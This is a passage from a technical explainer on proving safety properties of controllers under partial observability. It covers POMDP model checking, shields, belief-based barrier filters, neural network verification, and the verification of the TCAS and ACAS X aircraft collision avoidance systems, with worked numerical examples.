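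Adding the module also creates a new policy, which the researchers trained to imitate the original network's decisions. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms, which suggests that adding explanations reduces performance only slightly. But networks with similar average scores can still act differently in some situations, so an explanation from the modified network may not apply to the original one.

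The explanations helped the safety driver predict what the car would do on a private track, and they significantly improved the predictions of participants in larger online studies, who judged real driving situations from Las Vegas. Unlike the studies of Wang and colleagues, these tests used a network for a full-size car, and some took place in a moving vehicle. Both published accounts come from institutions that developed the method, and the track tests used an experimental driving network with known weaknesses.

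In another track test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the driving network was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that the network was not. It had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. After learning this, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist. CW-Net explained only the driving network's choice, which the emergency system had overruled, so the driver needed to know about both systems to understand the stop.

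## Proving properties of a finished policy

An explanation such as CW-Net's covers one decision at a time, whereas a proof can cover every possible run of a controller, including untested ones. Such a proof for a POMDP requires finite sets of states, actions and observations, known transition and observation probabilities, and a controller with finite memory.

### A controller and its world as one system

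If a finite-state controller is in memory node n and receives observation z, it takes the action δ(n, z) and moves to the node η(n, z). When engineers combine the controller with the POMDP, every pair of a hidden state and a memory node becomes one state of a larger system. The probability of moving from (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

Pr(s′, n′ | s, n) = Σ O(z|s) · T(s′|s, δ(n, z))

where the sum covers the observations z for which η(n, z) = n′. The controller has already settled every action, so the system is a Markov chain, which moves between its states with fixed probabilities. Linear equations give its expected reward and its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

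Suppose the junction car has two memory nodes. It is in node 1 at the start and after every alarm, and in node 2 after a single silent reading. It crosses as soon as it has heard two silent readings in a row, and until then it keeps listening. With two hidden states, the chain has four pairs and two endings:

| Hidden state and node | If the detector is silent | If the detector fires |
|---|---|---|
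| Clear, node 1 | Clear, node 2 (0.8) | Clear, node 1 (0.2) |
| Clear, node 2 | Safe crossing (0.8) | Clear, node 1 (0.2) |
| Ambulance, node 1 | Ambulance, node 2 (0.1) | Ambulance, node 1 (0.9) |
| Ambulance, node 2 | Collision (0.1) | Ambulance, node 1 (0.9) |

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of an eventual collision when there is an ambulance and the car is in node 1 or node 2. Then

x₁ = 0.1 x₂ + 0.9 x₁

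x₂ = 0.1 + 0.9 x₁

The first equation gives x₁ = x₂, and the second then gives x₁ = 1, so a collision is certain when an ambulance is present. The ambulance never leaves in this model, so a car that keeps listening will eventually get two silent readings in a row by chance, after 110 readings on average. An ambulance is present in one approach in ten, so the controller causes 100 collisions per 1,000 approaches. Simulated runs that stop after ten readings would show only about 8.

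Discounting also hides the fault. With a discount factor of 0.95 per reading, this controller has a value of 0.50, the same to two decimals as the earlier plan that gives up after the first alarm and causes one collision per 1,000 approaches.

The designer could add a third memory node for giving up, or decide that the model is unrealistic because ambulances do drive past. If the ambulance has gone with probability 0.2 after each wait, the same method gives 3.6 collisions per 1,000 approaches. If the detector also catches only six in ten ambulances, the figure rises to 35 per 1,000. These differences come only from the model, since the arithmetic is exact in each case.

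Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm build and solve these equations for systems with very many states. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that checking a controller is much easier than finding one. Checking takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller, whereas no algorithm can always decide whether a controller with the required level of safety exists.

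### Policies without a finite form

An online planner such as POMCP or DESPOT plans only for the situation it has reached, so a model checker has no finished policy to examine. The actions the planner would choose after all possible histories would define a policy, but the corresponding Markov chain would need a separate state for each of infinitely many histories. Chakraborty and colleagues add that, in practice, an online planner may discover only when the system is already running that no acceptable solution exists.

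A policy that HSVI computes in advance can have a similar problem. It has a finite list of α-vectors, but it chooses among them using the belief, and even a grid of 25 cells can lead to infinitely many beliefs.

The memory of a recurrent network is a list of real numbers, so it has no finite set of nodes. On a computer the number of combinations is finite, but 32 numbers of 32 bits each have about 10³⁰⁸, which is too many to check, so developers rely on simulated runs instead.

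### Lexpop: a learned policy with a checked value

Hudák and colleagues get around this problem with Lexpop, which replaces the trained network with a small controller that a model checker can evaluate. It has three steps:

1. **Training.** A recurrent network learns by deep reinforcement learning in a fast simulator built from the known POMDP. This takes about 23 minutes on a laptop processor.
2. **Extraction.** A program records what the trained network does in many simulated runs and fits a finite-state controller to the record, in two to eight minutes.
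3. **Checking.** Storm combines the controller with the POMDP and computes its exact value.

They tried two extraction methods. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches if the network behaves in statistically similar ways after them. The new method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first, but forces the second network's memory through a layer that selects one of a fixed number of nodes. The program then records the probabilities of each action and each next node for every combination of node and observation.

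The table compares Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading model-based solver that also produces checkable controllers. SAYNT had 30 minutes per problem. The Lexpop figures are averages over the middle half of ten training runs. Higher values are better in every row, and the last three rows give the probability of reaching a target.

| Problem | States | SAYNT, checked | Lexpop's network, simulated | Lexpop's SIG controller, checked |
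|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −48.7 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.5 | −7.4 | −7.7 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.1 | −12.6 | −12.7 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The learned controllers did better than SAYNT on all five of the larger problems. SAYNT did better on rocks-16 and about equally well on maze-10. On the largest problems, SAYNT mostly used an initial policy without memory, which it could not improve in the time available. The SIG controllers had only three memory nodes, so even a small amount of memory helped considerably.

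A model can therefore be used to prove properties of a policy even if a neural network found the policy. The training rewards do not have to match the final objective either. Hudák and colleagues gave extra reward for reaching the target and usually no penalty for failing, because penalties made the policies too cautious. They then used Storm to evaluate the resulting policies on the original objective.

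The proof covers only the extracted controller, and the network it imitates may act differently. The verified performance may also be poor. For drone-2-8-1, the controller is proven to reach its target 58% of the time, which would hardly justify deploying it. Lexpop also needs the complete POMDP, both for its simulator and for its proof.

The robust planning method of Hudák and colleagues, from the section on optimality guarantees, extends Lexpop to a set of models. In a problem with 400 models of moving obstacles, the average worst-case score was −87 for Lexpop and −2,114 for RFPG, an older method. But RFPG was so slow on this problem that they had to limit it to controllers without memory. On a small problem with 6,000 models of a rover, RFPG did slightly better (299 against 295). Extracting a controller from the network was harder with many models. In one task, the gap between the network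 and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues ran further tests and traced this to the controller's limited memory.

### Building a controller from a planner's answers

Chakraborty and colleagues start with a planner instead of a trained network. They prove that if any policy keeps the probability of staying safe above a given threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Their method, CPLUS, looks for such a controller by querying the planner, DESPOT, for its actions after selected histories.

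In the paper's example, a robot moves around a small grid and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot must stay out of bad cells and inside the grid with a probability above 0.7. DESPOT's first outputs lead to a one-node controller that always moves right. Storm rejects it and returns a counterexample in which four successful moves to the right take the robot off the grid, with probability 0.66. CPLUS then queries DESPOT about the histories along this path and finds a point where DESPOT would make the robot turn. The next controller has four nodes. It moves the robot right three times and then up and down between two safe cells. Storm computes a safety probability of 0.729, which meets the requirement, so the search ends.

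Any controller CPLUS returns meets the threshold in the model, however poor DESPOT's outputs were. But CPLUS may never return one, because it is guaranteed to finish only if DESPOT's outputs follow a policy that has a finite form and is safe enough. DESPOT also maximises discounted reward, which can only approximate the probability of staying safe forever. The approximation improves as the discount factor approaches 1, but the experiments used 0.95 throughout.

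CPLUS did better than PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, on some problems and worse on others. In one problem, a robot has to move right 50 times and then down, which needs a controller that can count. CPLUS found one with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes. On five random 20 × 20 grids with a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS failed on all of them, while PAYNT solved four almost instantly with single-node controllers. Storm's own search through beliefs solved the counting problem in about a second but achieved a safety probability of 0 on the grids, even after exploring millions of beliefs.

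CPLUS also slows down as the number of observations grows, and none of these problems had more than 66. Lexpop handled 158,000 observations. A small greyscale image has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, and a controller of this kind has to specify an action for each of them.

### Shields computed from a model

Engineers can compute in advance which actions are safe and block the rest, instead of checking a complete policy. The shields in the previous section came from an expert's rules, fitted to a planner's past decisions. A shield can also be computed directly from a model, and if the safety rule is strict enough, the computation doesn't need the model's probabilities.

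The strict rule requires a policy to reach a goal with probability 1 and enter an unsafe state with probability 0. Whether a policy can do this depends only on the set of possible states, called the belief support, and not on how likely each state is. A belief support is "winning" if some policy can satisfy the rule from it, and the shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is also winning. Requiring probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 makes the problem decidable, although the worst-case computing time is still exponential.

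*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues) combines such shields with deep reinforcement learning. Building the shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. If the only requirement is to avoid unsafe states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality, but it must not leave out any that do.

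The shields were tested on six grid tasks, such as crossing a grid without running out of fuel or hitting an obstacle. The table gives the average number of safety violations for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, across 5,000 episodes. In the last two rows, the shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
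| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The shield is one of the few methods that make trial and error safe. It can also speed up learning, because the agent no longer wastes episodes on crashes. On one task, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. Phasing out the shield left an agent that had mostly learned to avoid danger, which is a weaker assurance than the shield's original guarantee.

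*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds the same kind of shield to POMCP. In one example, a robot on a slippery floor moves one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. It knows it is in the second or third square of a row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. The shield blocks a move to the right, because from the third square the robot might slide into the obstacle.

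The simplest version checks each action once, before the search. Another version also checks actions in the simulated futures, so POMCP does not base its estimates on plans that the shield would later block. Computing one shield for the whole problem took more than an hour for three of the nine tasks, so Sheng and colleagues also divided problems into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a shield for each part. The table shows averages over ten runs for the version that uses these separate shields and checks actions during the search.

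| Task | States | Unsafe visits without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 964 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192 | −199 | 934 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | 540 |

With the shield, the robot never entered an unsafe state. On the largest task this cost almost half the reward.

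The guarantee has a gap because the shield checks only the states sampled as POMCP's particles, so it can miss a dangerous state that none of them represents. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this for the version that checks once before the search, and say that a large enough set of particles ensures safety. They used 10,000 particles, and a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be missing from a sample of that size about 37% of the time. Carr and colleagues avoid the gap by tracking the full set of possible states.

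A more basic limitation is that the controller often cannot be certain an action is safe. The junction car's detector misses one ambulance in ten, so an ambulance remains possible however many times the detector reports nothing, and a strict shield would never let the car cross. Strict shields suit problems in which the controller can rule out danger completely, for example by driving up to a rock and inspecting it. When sensors are noisy, engineers need a method that accepts a small, stated risk.

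### A safety filter for beliefs

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) offers such a method for robots that move continuously. It builds on control barrier functions, a standard tool for systems whose state is known. The designer chooses a function h(x), such as the distance to a wall, that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then changes the robot's commands only as much as needed to limit how fast h can fall. In the simplest form, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to half a metre per second, so it never reaches the wall.

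If the robot does not know where it is, the filter has to work with particles. Keeping all of them safe would often stop the robot completely, so Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how many must be safe. Suppose there are 99 particles, and the true state is effectively one more draw from the same distribution. If someone ranked all 100 from safest to most dangerous, the true state would be equally likely to have any rank. So if the filter keeps the 95 safest particles out of danger, the true state is safe with a probability of at least 95%. The general rule for N particles and an accepted risk δ is to protect the safest

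p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument does not require the belief to have any particular shape, and it allows for the limited number of particles. Vahs and colleagues rank each particle by the lowest value of h along its path since the last measurement, so the guarantee covers the whole interval between two measurements.

If the accepted risk is δ per interval, the guaranteed probability of safety over M intervals is (1 − δ)ᴹ. In two of the three simulated tasks, δ was 1%. With five measurements per second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so the guarantee for the run is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In the third task, δ was 10%, because otherwise the robot would not move at all, and the guarantee for ten seconds is about 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in up to 97% of those runs, but the theorem does not guarantee that rate.

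To guarantee 99% over 50 intervals, the designer must set δ to 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or 0.0002, which requires at least 4,975 particles. (The paper's formula uses 0.01 where 0.99 belongs and would allow a risk of 8.8% per interval.) A ten-minute run would need about 300,000 particles.

The proof also rests on several assumptions:

- the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, which is strictly true only as their number goes to infinity;
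- the barrier function would work if the state were known;
- a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one;
- the filter can always find a command that protects all the chosen particles.

The first assumption includes a correct sensor model, since a wrong one produces the wrong belief.

A filter that only prevents danger may leave a robot stuck. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal using noisy measurements of its distance from an antenna. With a simple goal-seeking controller and the filter, the robot stayed safe in 98% of runs but reached the goal in only 5%. Vahs and colleagues added a component, trained by deep reinforcement learning, that moves the robot to places where it can work out its position. The complete system reached the goal safely in 95% of runs. Two tree-search planners that optimise reward under a limit on cost never reached the goal, although Vahs and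 colleagues had to restate the task in terms of rewards and costs to use them.

The filter is fast enough for real hardware. It ran 50 times per second with 8,000 particles on a floating platform that could locate itself only by bumping into walls.

### Bounding the outputs of a neural network

Researchers can also prove properties of a neural network without replacing it. A verification tool takes a set of inputs and computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in the set.

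Suppose a tiny network receives a loudness x and computes a = max(0, 2x) and b = max(0, x + 0.5). The car crosses if a − b is above 0.2. To prove that the car waits whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6, a tool can first bound a and b separately. Since a is between 0.8 and 1.2 and b is between 0.9 and 1.1, a − b is at most 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. This doesn't prove that the car waits, because 0.3 is above 0.2. The bound is loose because it combines the largest a, which occurs when x is 0.6, with the smallest b, which occurs when x is 0.4. If the tool splits the range at 0.5 and repeats the calculation, the upper bound is 0.1 for the lower half and 0.2 for the upper half, which completes the proof.

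Larger networks are harder to verify because each unit of the form max(0, x) either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. If 50 units could do either within the input set, there are up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases. Good tools rule out most of these without examining each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of such units. A larger input set can increase that number, so the difficulty depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network.

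Developers of these tools compare them every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers of the 2026 round name scalability and speed as the main points of comparison (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

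A typical property to prove about an image-processing network is that small changes to one given image do not change the output. If each of 10,000 pixels may stay the same or become one brightness level lighter or darker, the set contains 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷¹, images, which is too many to test. But they are all nearly identical to the original. If the original shows a street, for example, the set does not include a view of that street from a metre further back.

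### From single outputs to closed-loop behaviour

A proof about a network's outputs does not establish that a car is safe. The tiny network above waits at every loudness between 0.4 and 0.6, but whether waiting is right depends on where the ambulance is and what happens next. Manzanas Lopez (2022) similarly distinguishes VNN-COMP, which tests properties of networks alone, from a companion competition on the closed-loop behaviour of a physical system and its network controller.

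Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, show how to get from one to the other. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells and use a verification tool to find every action that the network could choose somewhere in each cell. They then compute an upper bound on the probability of failure from each cell c:

P(c) = max over possible actions a of Σ T(c′|c, a) P(c′)

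Taking the maximum means assuming that the network always picks the worst action possible in the cell. If an outcome could lead to several cells, the calculation also uses the worst of them.

In an example from Katz and colleagues, an agent has to avoid a pit on a slippery surface. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Suppose the pit is to the right, and the failure bounds for the cells above, below and to the left are 0.3, 0 and 0.1. Moving up then has a failure probability of at most 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.32, and moving right has one of at most 0.74. The cell gets the lower bound if the tool can prove that the network always moves up there, but the whole cell gets the higher one if the network moves right in even one corner of it. Katz and colleagues reduce this overestimate by splitting cells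 only where the network could choose more than one action.

They applied the method to networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which the next section covers. These networks have only a few inputs. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells for five inputs, but 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a 10,000-pixel image. Splitting cells selectively helps, but not enough to offset a difference that large.

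The companion competition had four tools and 12 problems in 2026. Its networks have no memory and take the physical state as input, so solving every problem would not show that the tools can verify a recurrent policy that drives from camera images.

### Why camera images remain out of reach

All these proofs require a model of the world. Storm requires every probability, a strict shield requires every possible transition, Vahs and colleagues need a sensor model for their particles, and Katz and colleagues need to know how each action changes the state. To prove that a camera-based controller is safe, engineers would also need the observation model that planners lack, which describes the images the camera may produce in each state.

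A description that allows any image in any state is cautious and easy to write, but useless. No image would then rule out a danger, so a strict shield would block every action that could be dangerous in some state. Engineers could instead train a generative network to produce realistic images and prove that the controller is safe for every image the network can generate. The proof would cover only those images, so they would still have to show that the real camera never produces any others.

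A more practical option is to treat an image classifier as a sensor with known error rates. Suppose a classifier reports a red light as green in one image out of 100, and the car enters the junction after two green reports in a row. If the errors are independent, a model checker will calculate a 1 in 10,000 probability that two images of a red light mislead the car. But suppose all the errors come from low sun, which affects one approach in 100 and lasts through both images. The classifier's error rate is the same, but the probability is now 1 in 100. Engineers can correct the calculation by adding low sun to the model as a hidden state, but only if they know that low sun causes the errors.

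## Aircraft collision avoidance as a case in service

Guarantees are easier to prove for aircraft collision avoidance than for driving by camera. Most aircraft carry transponders, which reply to radio signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude, so a controller can work from a few numbers instead of images. The system on today's airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a belief-based planning method. Regulators have approved the airliner version, ACAS Xa, but it had not entered service by June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026).

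Both systems are a last resort for the final minute before a possible collision, when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. A traffic advisory alerts the pilots to a nearby aircraft. A resolution advisory gives them an instruction, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and this instruction takes priority over those from air traffic control.

### Readable rules that were hard to change

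*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory. The system first extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to the closest approach and the expected miss distance are below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough. In one example, the aircraft is climbing and needs 400 feet of separation. Levelling off would not provide this but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS selects that descent rather than one at 2,500 feet per minute.

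Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow the advisories.

Anyone can follow these steps, but the full system has many more rules for noisy sensors and unusual encounters. Katz and colleagues explain that changing any rule or threshold can have far-reaching and unpredictable effects on collision risk and the number of alerts. Even small changes therefore need extensive analysis.

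A flaw in the rules of TCAS version 7.0 contributed to a collision that killed 71 people over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that this version could reverse an advisory that was no longer working, for example from "climb" to "descend", but not if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend, not knowing that their TCAS advisory was to climb, and they descended. The crew of a Boeing 757 followed their own advisory to descend, and the aircraft collided. Version 7.1 corrects the flaw, but Europe did not make it mandatory until 2015, as FlightGlobal notes.

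Version 7.1 also changed an advisory that pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant to climb or descend less steeply, but a study of French airspace in 2004 and 2005 found 15 cases in which pilots did the opposite. The new wording is "Level off, level off". How well pilots understand an advisory depends on details such as wording at least as much as on how the computer chose it.

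### How ACAS X computes its table

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that gives a cost for each advisory in each situation. To keep the table small, its designers describe a situation with very few variables. The vertical logic uses five:

- the difference in altitude;
- the vertical speed of the own aircraft (the one that carries the system);
- the vertical speed of the intruder (the other aircraft);
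- the previous advisory;
- the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

Climbing or descending hardly affects horizontal motion, so one variable can represent all of that motion. The horizontal logic, which is for aircraft that can also avoid collisions by turning, uses seven variables.

The designers then specify how situations change. In their model, the intruder accelerates at random, and pilots take a random time to respond. They assign a very large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Dynamic programming computes the table by working backwards from the moment the aircraft meet.

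A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The aircraft collide if they are at the same altitude when no time steps remain, and a collision costs 1,000. Without an advisory, the altitude difference stays the same with probability 0.5 and moves one level up or down with probability 0.25 each. Climbing costs 10 per time step and takes the own aircraft up one level with probability 0.8. Otherwise the difference stays the same. Descending works the same way in the opposite direction, so the costs below the intruder mirror those above it. Each cell gives the expected cost of no advisory, then that of climbing.

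| Time steps left | Same altitude | One level above the intruder | Two levels above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 / 210 | 250 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| 2 | 110 / 60 | 57.5 / 12 | 2.5 / 10 |
| 3 | 36 / 31.6 | 21.6 / 14.4 | 4.3 / 10.5 |
| 4 | 23.0 / 27.8 | 16.2 / 16.3 | 5.9 / 11.4 |

With one step left and both aircraft at the same altitude, the cost of no advisory is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, and the cost of climbing is 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210. The calculation for the row below uses the lower cost in each cell. With two steps left, the cost of climbing from the same altitude is 10 + 0.2 × 210 + 0.8 × 10 = 60.

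With four steps left, it is better to wait even at the same altitude, because the aircraft may drift apart without an advisory. Katz and colleagues show the same pattern in a simplified version of the ACAS X policy. If both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, it is better to wait until it is clear which will be higher. The policy also gives no advisory if a collision is too close for climbing or descending to prevent it. This is optimal under the chosen penalties, since an advisory would add a penalty without preventing the collision, but it might surprise a pilot.

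### Averaging the table over the belief

The costs in the table are for exactly known situations, but in flight ACAS X has only noisy measurements. Its tracking software therefore produces a belief in the form of weighted samples. ACAS X averages each advisory's cost over the belief and chooses the advisory with the lowest average. This method is QMDP, the shortcut that Tan and Xu used beyond their search depth.

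Suppose two time steps are left in the small example, and the own aircraft is two levels above the intruder with probability 0.8 and at the same altitude with probability 0.2. The average cost is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 110 = 24 for issuing no advisory, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 for climbing, and about 26 for descending. ACAS X would therefore advise climbing, even though issuing no advisory has a lower cost in the more probable situation. TCAS cannot weigh the two possibilities this way because it works from a single estimate of each aircraft's position.

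QMDP requires little computation in flight, but it averages costs calculated as if the situation will be fully known from the next step on. Under that assumption, more information has no value, so a QMDP controller never gives up reward to obtain it. In the earlier junction example, it would leave the noisy fan on. QMDP also has no optimality guarantee for the POMDP, because the dynamic programming is optimal only for a simplified problem in which nothing is hidden.

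This weakness probably matters less for aircraft than for the junction car. ACAS X receives new measurements about once a second whatever it advises, so it rarely needs a manoeuvre just to learn more. An uncrewed aircraft that relies on a camera could be an exception, because the camera measures an intruder's direction but not its distance. Turning can help the aircraft estimate the distance, but QMDP would never advise a turn for that reason.

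ACAS X also adjusts the averaged costs during flight. Near the ground, it adds costs to discourage advisories to descend. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, one system selects its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The other then adds a large cost to every advisory that conflicts with that message. With several intruders, ACAS X scores each advisory by its worst result against any of them and picks the one with the best score. The dynamic programming does not include these adjustments, so the complete system would have no optimality guarantee even if its measurements were perfect.

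### A proof compared with 649 billion situations

The table is too large to read like a list of rules, but a computer can check all of its entries. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the designers of ACAS Xa to do this for a development version of the system, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

That version combined two sub-tables, one with 698,819 points and the other with 38,053,125. Each point in the first describes the horizontal distance and relative motion of the aircraft, and can occur with 928,125 combinations of vertical speeds, altitude difference and advisory status, which makes about 649 billion situations.

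For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues derived a formula for its safe region, the set of situations in which following the advisory prevents a near mid-air collision. They define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then checked whether each situation in the table was in the safe region of the advisory given for it.

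Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second. One receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and its pilot responds at once with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, during which the two aircraft close by about 4,440 feet. The advisory is safe only if the aircraft are at least 4,940 feet apart when it is issued, which leaves the required 500 feet between them.

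The proof relies on several assumptions:

- the system knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly;
- the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed;
- the pilot follows each advisory with at least a stated acceleration, after a limited delay;
- the pilot keeps following the advisory, so it has to be safe without any later correction.

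For pilots who respond after three seconds, 97.7% of the situations were either safe or had no alternative advisory that could make them safe. The 97.7% combines these two groups, so it is not the share that Jeannin and colleagues proved safe. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion situations, the table's advisory was outside its safe region although a safer one was available. For pilots who respond immediately, the figures were 97.6% and 2.4%.

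The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the table has more points in dangerous areas and many of its situations may hardly ever occur. In many of the counterexamples, ACAS X would also have corrected its advice later.

Some counterexamples nevertheless revealed real faults. In one, the own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 4,000 feet away, 1,200 feet higher, and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still well apart horizontally, and the own aircraft would then pass far above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", so the own aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends into it. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began to improve them.

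In another counterexample, the table gives no advisory when the intruder is 1,000 feet above the own aircraft, 150 feet away horizontally, and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. An immediate advisory to descend would prevent a near collision, but an advisory one second later would be too late if the own aircraft had started to climb.

The check also did not cover the cost adjustments during flight, encounters with several intruders, intruders with their own collision avoidance system, or situations between the table's points, where ACAS X interpolates. Checking the points does not establish which advisory ACAS X will give between them. Suppose advisory A costs 0 at one point and 10 at the next, B costs 10 at the first and 0 at the second, and C costs 4 at both. Halfway between them, A and B cost 5 and C costs 4, so ACAS X chooses C, although it is not the best advisory at either point.

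Jeannin and colleagues suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X, for example by replacing any advisory outside its safe region with a safe one. This would work much like the shields described in the section on proofs.

### A neural copy of an early table

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. An early version needed such a large table that researchers compressed it about a thousandfold by training 45 neural networks to reproduce it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These networks copied a planner's table and did not learn by deep reinforcement learning. They were a prototype, so their faults are not evidence about the approved ACAS Xa.

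The networks became a popular test case for verification tools. Most studies checked single outputs, for example whether a network always advises a turn when an intruder approaches from directly ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead examined whether the aircraft would avoid each other.

The analysis assumed that the sensors were perfect, the own aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions made the problem as easy as possible for the networks. A real system must cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

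Their method starts from every possible near collision and works backwards one second at a time:

1. It divides the near collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier situations, with positions, speeds and headings rounded to a grid, and keeps the ones in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the near collision.
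4. It repeats the last two steps until no earlier situation is left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the networks are not yet active.

If no chain of situations leads back to that distance, the rounded system is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks, without rounding, to check whether the near collision still happens.

With the original networks, the search usually found near collisions in under a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, an intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks advised a turn that took the aircraft back into it.

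In a third case, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed the point directly behind the own aircraft, where its value jumps from −180° to 180°. One of the networks' inputs therefore changed from one extreme to the other, although the intruder had barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

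They tested only the networks, so their results do not show which faults came from compressing the table and which were already in it. The slow aircraft might have needed an earlier warning than any controller with the same range could give.

Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for a faster own aircraft. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using a finer grid that rounded positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. With the original networks, they found a near collision when the own aircraft was flying slightly slower, at 964 feet per second.

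They also compared their search with random simulation. For each of two kinds of encounter, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal conditions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, there was only about one near collision in every 14 batches.

| Type of encounter | Fastest own aircraft in a near collision, 150 million random encounters | Fastest found by the backward search |
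|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
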